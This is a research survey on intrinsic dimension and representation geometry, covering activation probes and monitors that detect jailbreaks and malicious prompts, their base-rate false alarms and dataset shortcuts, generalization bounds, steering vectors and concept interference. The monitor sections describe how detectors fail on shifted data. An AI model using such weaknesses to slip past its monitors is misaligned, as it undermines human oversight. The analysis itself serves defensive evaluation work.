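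*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 data sets to measure how a prompt's source data set affects a probe of Llama 3.1 8B's representations. The probe's AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same data sets, but 0.912 when the test prompts came from a data set not used in training. At its default threshold, the probe caught only 43% of the harmful requests in one new data set. A separate classifier identified which data set a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy. Seven standard techniques for reducing reliance on the source data set failed to close the gap in AUC.

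In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after each prompt asking the model to classify it, then read the representation at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUC on new data sets by up to about four percentage points. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign", so most of the benefit came from asking for a classification at all.

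These tests of wording and source used the representations rather than dimension estimates. An estimate discards most information about individual words, so it might be less sensitive to alarming vocabulary. It can still reflect length and format. Viswanathan and colleagues trained their probe on each of three data sets in turn and tested it on the others, and they report that it transferred well from two of them. A stricter test would use benign and malicious prompts from the same source, matched for length and surprisal.

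### One attack in 10,000 prompts

The studies by Viswanathan, Yung, Kadali and their colleagues used roughly equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts. Attacks are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of alarms would be false at the same error rates. David and Fomin treat a 1% false-positive rate as a strict standard for a deployed monitor.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, 100 of which are attacks. A detector that flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts raises 9,999 false alarms. If it also catches 70% of attacks, as Feng and colleagues' best monitor did for jailbreaks, it raises 70 correct alarms, so only one alarm in 144 is a real attack. Catching all 100 attacks would improve this only to one in 101. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, the detector with the 70% catch rate would be correct in 98.6% of its alarms.

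The false-positive rate may also be higher in use than in testing. If 1% of the harmless prompts were in a language missing from the detector's reference data, and the detector flagged 98.4% of those, as happened with Swahili, the overall rate would rise from 1% to about 2%.

For half of the alarms to be real attacks, the detector would have to flag no more than about 7 in every 100,000 harmless prompts. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take about 43,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. CurvaLID's main test used 1,200 harmless prompts, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, or about 2,500 per million harmless prompts.

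A developer could instead send flagged prompts to a slower second check. If that check also flagged 1% of harmless prompts and its errors were independent of the first detector's, only about 100 false alarms would remain. In practice, more than that would probably remain, because both checks are likely to flag the same unusual but harmless prompts.

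## Predicting generalization and the effects of steering

Researchers also use intrinsic dimension to make predictions about a whole model instead of a single image or prompt. Most of these predictions are about generalization, a model's accuracy on inputs it didn't train on. Those inputs may come from the training distribution or from a shifted one, and a result for one may not hold for the other. Jailbreaks can also be failures of generalization, but the studies below measured performance on images, text classification and control tasks.

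### Why fewer dimensions should need fewer examples

The typical distance from a new input to the nearest of n training examples shrinks like n^(−1/d), as the gaps between data points do. Suppose a model gets every training example right, and neither its answer nor the correct one changes by more than L per unit of distance. Then its error on the new input is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest example, so the bound on its average error also shrinks like n^(−1/d).

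A more general version uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Weed and Bach proved in 2019 that the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/d) when d is above 2. The ambient dimension does not appear in the exponent. With the constant set to 1, the distances are:

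| Examples | d = 10 | d = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

A thousand times more data halves the distance when d is 10 but reduces it by only 16% when d is 40. Halving it when d is 40 takes about a trillion times more data.

This is the worst-case rate for tasks where we know only that the answer changes gradually. Many tasks are easier. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function of 40 variables, 41 well-chosen, noise-free examples determine it. The argument also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it doesn't apply when the distribution shifts.

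### Early evidence from images

In 2021, Pope, Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They used the Levina–Bickel estimator with MacKay and Ghahramani's averaging. When they increased the number of neighbours from 3 to 20, the estimates rose from 7 to 13 for MNIST, from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

To check the estimator, Pope and colleagues needed realistic images of known dimension. They used BigGAN, an image generator that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. Fixing all but ten of those numbers limits the images to at most ten dimensions, because a smooth generator can't increase the dimension of its input. The estimates rose with the number of free inputs and were close to the limit when it was low. The true dimension may be lower than the limit, since some inputs may barely affect the image.

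Pope and colleagues also used the generator to run a controlled learning experiment. When they freed more of its inputs, classifiers needed more training examples to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the images, which raises D but not d, made little difference. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 images to raise their intrinsic dimension also made them harder to learn from. In all of these experiments, the test images came from the same source as the training images. The experiment with generated images provides the best evidence because the task and the network stayed the same, although freeing more inputs may also have made the classes harder to tell apart.

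In 2024, Konz and Mazurowski extended this work to medical images in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*. They trained six models on eleven data sets of photographs and radiological scans. Test error rose with the dimension of the data, but more steeply for the scans. They attributed part of the difference to label sharpness, which measures how different the labels of similar images can be. Two scans with different labels may be almost identical except for a small tumour. Higher label sharpness corresponds to a larger L in the argument above.

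Konz and Mazurowski also derived a version of the rate for representations. As Mordacq and colleagues restate it, a model that classifies all N training examples correctly has a test error at most on the order of N^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of its representations. The test data again came from the training distribution. The only result about off-distribution inputs concerned label sharpness instead of dimension. Models trained on data with sharper labels were easier to fool with adversarial examples.

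In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues found that, across their ImageNet classifiers, the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension at the last hidden layer had a correlation of 0.94 with the error on ordinary test images, so more accurate networks tended to have lower estimates. When they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, its final layers had higher estimates than when it was trained on the correct labels. But within families such as ResNet, larger networks tend to be more accurate, so size could affect both dimension and error. Accuracy may also lower the dimension, because a network that classifies images confidently places each class in a tight cluster.

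### A bound based on the representations

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, tried to explain the correlation with a bound on test loss. Leaving out smaller terms and one for uncertainty in the labels, it is

test loss ≤ training loss + L · C · n^(−1/d)

where d is the dimension of the representations at some layer, C is a constant, and L limits how sharply the loss can change as those representations change. A low-dimensional layer doesn't help much if the later layers magnify small differences. At the output there are no later layers, so L no longer depends on the rest of the network.

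They tested this on five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, treating each class in each network as a separate data point. Classes with a higher output dimension had a larger gap between training and test loss. Among larger pre-trained models, lower dimension correlated with higher accuracy on ImageNet and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. None of these experiments used test data shifted away from the training distribution.

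Class difficulty can explain differences between classes within one network, but model size can't. If a network's predictions for a class are uncertain, its outputs for that class vary more, which can raise their estimated dimension.

The bound explains these results less well than it seems to. It applies to a model fixed before anyone draws the n examples, but the CIFAR experiments measured the gap for networks that had learned from the examples in the training loss. For a fixed model, the average of a bounded loss over n examples is typically within about 1/√n of its true value, whatever the dimension. With 10,000 examples, that is 0.01, while n^(−1/d) gives 0.40 when d is 10.

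Yu, Ouyang and colleagues also changed the dimension directly by narrowing the third layer of a six-layer network from 100 neurons to 10. This lowered the layer's estimated dimension but made the network more sensitive to small changes. The gap between training and test loss did not shrink consistently, so reducing the dimension is not a reliable way to improve generalization, even on unshifted data.

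### Local dimension, model size and the brain

In a related study from the same laboratory, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared vision models with each other and with the human brain. They gave each model photographs that people had viewed during brain scans, then measured how well a linear formula could predict the brain responses from the model's representations. In some higher visual areas, the median model reached about 60% of the best score that noise in the scans allows.

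Models with lower local dimension predicted brain responses better, had representations more like those of the most accurate model, and were more accurate on ImageNet. Estimates from small neighbourhoods were generally more informative than estimates from large ones. In an extended analysis of 51 models of four types, the correlations were weaker but still significant. That analysis used the neighbourhood sizes that had worked best before, 50 for accuracy and 1,000 for brain responses. Choosing the sizes this way may exaggerate the correlations, and an estimate from 1,000 neighbours is hardly local.

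The accuracy figures are for ordinary ImageNet images, so they do not measure performance on shifted data. Predicting brain responses does not measure generalization.

Model size could explain most of the link between local dimension and accuracy. The logarithm of the number of parameters had a correlation of −0.76 with local dimension and 0.95 with ImageNet accuracy. Given these two figures, we would expect a correlation of about −0.72 between dimension and accuracy even if size were the only thing connecting them. Models trained on more data also had both lower dimension and higher accuracy. A better test would compare models of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

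### Choosing among self-supervised models

Self-supervised models learn from unlabelled images, but developers usually need labels to measure how useful the representations are. They freeze the model and train a linear classifier on its representations. Mordacq and colleagues proposed using the spanning-tree estimate of dimension instead. For the largest model in their timing test, the estimate took about 13 minutes, compared with 323 for the linear classifier.

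Across 33 models, the rank correlation between dimension and accuracy was about −0.8 on four image data sets, so models with lower-dimensional representations tended to be more accurate. The dimension of a model's ImageNet representations also predicted its accuracy on other data sets, including photographs of plants and animals. However, the linear classifier for each data set was trained on images from that data set. This tests whether representations transfer to new tasks, but not whether a trained classifier stays accurate when its inputs shift.

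ImageNet-v2, a newer test set for the same categories, comes closer to a test on shifted data. Dimension predicted accuracy there too, but the correlation could follow from accuracy on the original test set, since models that do well on that set usually do well on the new one. The 33 models also differ greatly in size and training method.

The correlation was less useful for choosing between versions of one model. For each of three training methods, Mordacq and colleagues varied the training settings and picked the version with the lowest dimension. The table compares its ImageNet accuracy with that of the version chosen by RankMe, which picks the version whose representations spread over the most linear directions.

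| Method | Range of accuracy | Lowest dimension | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5–69.1% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| DINO | 48.4–69.1% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| I-JEPA | 49.0–66.5% | 66.4% | 61.9% |

Choosing the version with the lowest dimension avoided the worst versions in all three cases. But when only VICReg's learning rate varied, the chosen version had 62.3% accuracy, near the bottom of the 62.2–66.5% range.

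RankMe's success is compatible with the rule that lower intrinsic dimension is better, because RankMe measures how many linear directions the representations spread over. Representations can spread over many directions and still have a low intrinsic dimension, like the closed curve that circles in ten planes at once.

### When compression makes predictions worse

Lower dimension is not always better, even on data from the training distribution. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, studied regression, where a network predicts continuous numbers, such as the forces that move a simulated robot's joints, instead of choosing a class. They used TwoNN to compare the dimension of the last layer's representations with that of the correct answers.

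When the representations had a lower dimension than the answers, both training and test errors were high. Suppose a robot must control two joints independently, so the answers fill a square. If the representations lie on a curve, a smooth final layer can only produce another curve, which misses almost all of the square. The error need not be large, though, because a curve with enough turns can pass close to every point. A classifier with ten classes, by contrast, needs only ten outputs, so its representations can lose all variation within each class without reducing accuracy.

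When the representations had a higher dimension than the answers, the effect on test error depended on the data. With few examples or noisy answers, test error was lowest when the two dimensions were about equal, and raising the dimension of the representations further led to overfitting. With plenty of clean data, test error kept falling as the dimension of the representations rose.

Most of these tests used data from the training distribution, but in one, trained networks controlled a simulated running robot. This involves some distribution shift, because a network's mistakes can put the robot in positions that the training demonstrations did not include. Performance was again best when the two dimensions were about equal, and a small difference in test error could mean a large difference in performance. However, Andriopoulos and colleagues changed the dimension by varying network width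 and weight decay, either of which could affect performance in other ways.

### A better-controlled test on new classes

The clearest evidence about shifted data comes from *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), in which Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues trained many image classifiers on one data set, such as CIFAR-10, and tested their representations on different classes, such as those in CIFAR-100. Networks with almost the same accuracy on the original classes performed very differently on the new ones. Lower dimension, measured using only the original classes, predicted worse performance on the new ones, which is the opposite of what most of the earlier correlations showed.

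Their "effective dimension" differs from TwoNN. It describes how hard it is to separate classes with a flat boundary after projecting the representations onto random directions, and gives the most weight to points that affect the boundary. The number of random directions needed to separate P classes is

N = P · D_eff / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

where D_eff is the effective dimension, R measures the spread within each class, and Ψ is a number between 0 and 1 called the utility. For two classes with R = 1, Ψ = 0.5 and D_eff = 20, N is 40. Halving the effective dimension alone reduces N to 20, which makes the familiar classes easier to separate. Halving the utility as well brings N back to 40. Two networks can therefore separate the familiar classes equally well with very different geometry. Chou and colleagues found that reductions in both quantities predicted poor results on new classes, and suggest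 that the networks had specialised too much in the original task.

They then compared two published versions of each of 20 ImageNet models. The newer version always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but where the older version had higher effective dimension and utility, it tended to do better on new data sets. Neither model size nor ImageNet accuracy can explain that result. However, the newer versions used different training methods, which could have affected both these measures and performance on new data sets.

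Mordacq and colleagues found that lower dimension was associated with better transfer, but they used a different measure and compared models that differed much more in size and accuracy. Computing both measures on the same models would show whether the disagreement comes from the measure or the choice of models.

| Study | Test data | Dimension associated with better results | Other possible explanation |
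|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | Same source as training | Lower, in the data | Harder classes |
| Konz and Mazurowski | Same source | Lower, in the data | Other differences between data sets |
| Ansuini and colleagues | Same source | Lower, in the last hidden layer | Size and accuracy |
| Yu, Ouyang and colleagues | Same source | Lower, at the output | Difficulty of classes; size |
| Yu, Ma and colleagues | Ordinary ImageNet images | Lower, locally | Size and amount of training data |
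| Mordacq and colleagues | New tasks; a newer ImageNet test | Lower, by spanning tree | Size and ordinary accuracy |
| Andriopoulos and colleagues | Same source; simulated control | Near that of the answers, or higher with ample clean data | Width and weight decay |
| Chou and colleagues | New classes | Higher effective dimension | Training method |

### Steering and the usual region of activations

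Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The standard method adds a vector v to the representation h at one layer:

h′ = h + m · v

The number m sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average difference between the representations of two contrasting sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers.

Strong steering often makes a language model's output incoherent. One explanation is that ordinary representations lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and the later layers have only learned to process points near it. If the manifold is curved, moving in a straight line along the steering direction v eventually leaves it, and a large steering strength m moves the representation far from it. This explanation concerns representations, not the input data, so it only requires representations to lie near a manifold at the scale of the intervention.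 It doesn't depend on what the layer-wise estimates of dimension measure.

Days of the week are a simple example of the problem. Suppose their representations are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, whereas every day is at distance 1. The shorter path around the circle would instead pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

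### Straight paths and curved paths

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the representations at one layer for each possible answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages and another to the model's ordinary output probabilities.

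Steering the model meant replacing its representation with points along either a straight line or the fitted curve between two answers. The most probable answer moved through the days in order along the curve. Along the straight line, it often jumped between distant days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

The table gives the average distance between the steered output probabilities and the curve of ordinary outputs, added up along each path. Lower values mean more natural outputs.

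| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path has a built-in advantage because it passes near the average representations for the answers in between, which aren't used to construct the straight path. Joining neighbouring averages with straight lines would be a useful control, because it would include the same answers without a smooth curve.

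Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for representations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the curve of ordinary representations more closely than straight lines did (R² of 0.47–0.78, compared with 0.23–0.42). This is better evidence because they did not optimize the paths to follow that curve. But they searched only the 32 directions in which ordinary representations vary most, so they couldn't find solutions far outside those directions.

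The results also held for two-dimensional grids that the model learned from its prompt, and for a small network that predicts video frames. Steering that network along a straight path blurred the car in the video, while steering along a curved path moved the car smoothly up a hill. In all these tasks, the researchers already knew the concept and that it had one or two dimensions. It is less clear how to fit a manifold for something like honesty, whose possible values have no obvious order.

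### A model that assumes its mechanism

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how steering strength, m, affects a model's preference and utility. Preference is how strongly the model favours one of two opposite answers, and utility is how likely it is to give either one. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference at first changed in proportion to m, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as steering became stronger in either direction.

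To explain this, they assumed that a representation has a "validity" that decreases with distance from the manifold. For positive m, their formula is

V(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / s)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which the steered representation meets the manifold, and s and p control how quickly validity falls. They modelled preference as a straight line in m multiplied by validity, plus a constant. If m₀ is 0, s is 4, p is 1 and the line is simply m, preference is 0.8 at m = 1, reaches a peak of 1 at m = 2, and falls back to 0.8 at m = 4. The formula can therefore describe steering that works at first and then stops working.

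The fitted curves matched the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. But Xu and colleagues assumed that leaving the manifold causes the decline, so the close fit isn't evidence that it does. They fitted m₀, s and p to the output curves instead of measuring distances between representations. With separate values for positive and negative m, the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, enough to fit many smooth curves regardless of their cause.

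Their measure of utility is also narrow. It adds the probabilities of two specific answers, so it falls if the model writes a different but sensible answer. A direct test would measure how far each steered representation is from ordinary ones, then check whether that distance predicts incoherent text better than m does. The test should include steering vectors of the same length that keep representations closer to the manifold.

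The later layers can turn an unusually large addition into a specific behaviour rather than just degraded output. Distance from the manifold alone would not predict this. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt designed these vectors to have such effects, so ordinary steering vectors may behave more simply.

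### Dimension and steerability

A steering vector may fail even at moderate strengths. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested whether geometry can predict which vectors will work, using six language models and 38 data sets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Each example had a desired and an undesired answer. They defined steerability as how quickly the model's preference for the desired answer rises as m increases.

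For each layer and data set, they subtracted the representation of the undesired answer from that of the desired one. The average of these differences was the steering vector, and TwoNN gave the dimension of the set of differences. They compared this with several measures of how well the two kinds of answer separate, including a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (total variance of desired + total variance of undesired)

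If the vector has length 2 and the two variances are 3 and 5, the ratio is 2²/(3 + 5), or 0.5. The other measures were the average alignment of the individual differences with the vector, and manifold capacity, which is high when the two sets remain separable after being projected onto a few random directions.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, by model | After controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|
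| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 |
| Average alignment | 0.63–0.82 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | 0.07 |

Intrinsic dimension was the weakest predictor in every model, and controlling for layer removed nearly all of its correlation with steering. Higher dimension correlated with better steering on truthfulness and safety data but worse steering on personas.

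This is partly because TwoNN uses only the distances between the differences. Adding the same vector to every difference leaves those distances and the estimate unchanged, but it changes the average difference, which is the steering vector. The estimate therefore contains no direct information about the steering vector's length or direction, whereas the signal-to-noise ratio depends on its length.

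In artificial data with a known correct direction, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction, compared with −0.42 for intrinsic dimension. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only vectors made from average differences and only multiple-choice answers, and they did not measure fluency. Their results show that dimension is a poor guide to which vectors work, but not whether leaving the manifold makes text incoherent.

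### Predicting errors from feature geometry

Other geometric measurements can support more specific predictions. The Kempner Institute's *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), a November blog post, introduces a method for finding combinations of concepts that a language model will probably get wrong, without running the model on them. The paper behind the post, also titled *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), traces such errors to overlap between the directions that represent different concepts.

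A model can represent more concepts than it has activations by letting the concepts' directions overlap. If only a few concepts are active at once and there is no noise, it is possible in principle to recover all of them exactly. With noise, similar directions are harder to tell apart. Suppose two concepts have directions of length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. If only the second concept is active, with strength 1, projecting onto the first concept's direction gives 0.8 even though the first concept is absent.

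The method estimates the directions from examples of each concept on its own. To predict whether a model can recall the capital of Spain in Spanish, for instance, it uses the representation of the English version of the question and the main directions in which Spanish texts vary. It first subtracts the average of each broad cluster of representations, because differences such as prompt type would otherwise dominate the angles. The interference score is then

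interference = largest value, over all directions i, of (1/k) · Σ |cos(i, j)|

where k is the number of relevant directions and the sum covers every other direction j. For three directions with cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the direction with the most overlap has a sum of 0.8, so the score is 0.8/3, or 0.27.

Lu and colleagues first tested the score on small models that turn commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. They trained the models on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands and tested them on new combinations of familiar words, which is a controlled shift from the training distribution. Accuracy was lowest on the commands with the highest interference scores and rose almost steadily as the researchers included commands with lower scores. The score also predicted larger language models' errors in answering questions that require two linked facts and in recalling facts in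 different languages.

A single dimension estimate for a layer can't rank combinations in this way. Two directions at right angles and two directions 10 degrees apart both span two dimensions, but their cosines are 0 and 0.98. The interference score distinguishes these cases and gives a separate prediction for each combination. It also requires more information than a dimension estimate. Someone has to list the concepts and supply examples of each, and Lu and colleagues used a validation set of 10% of the data to choose the layer.
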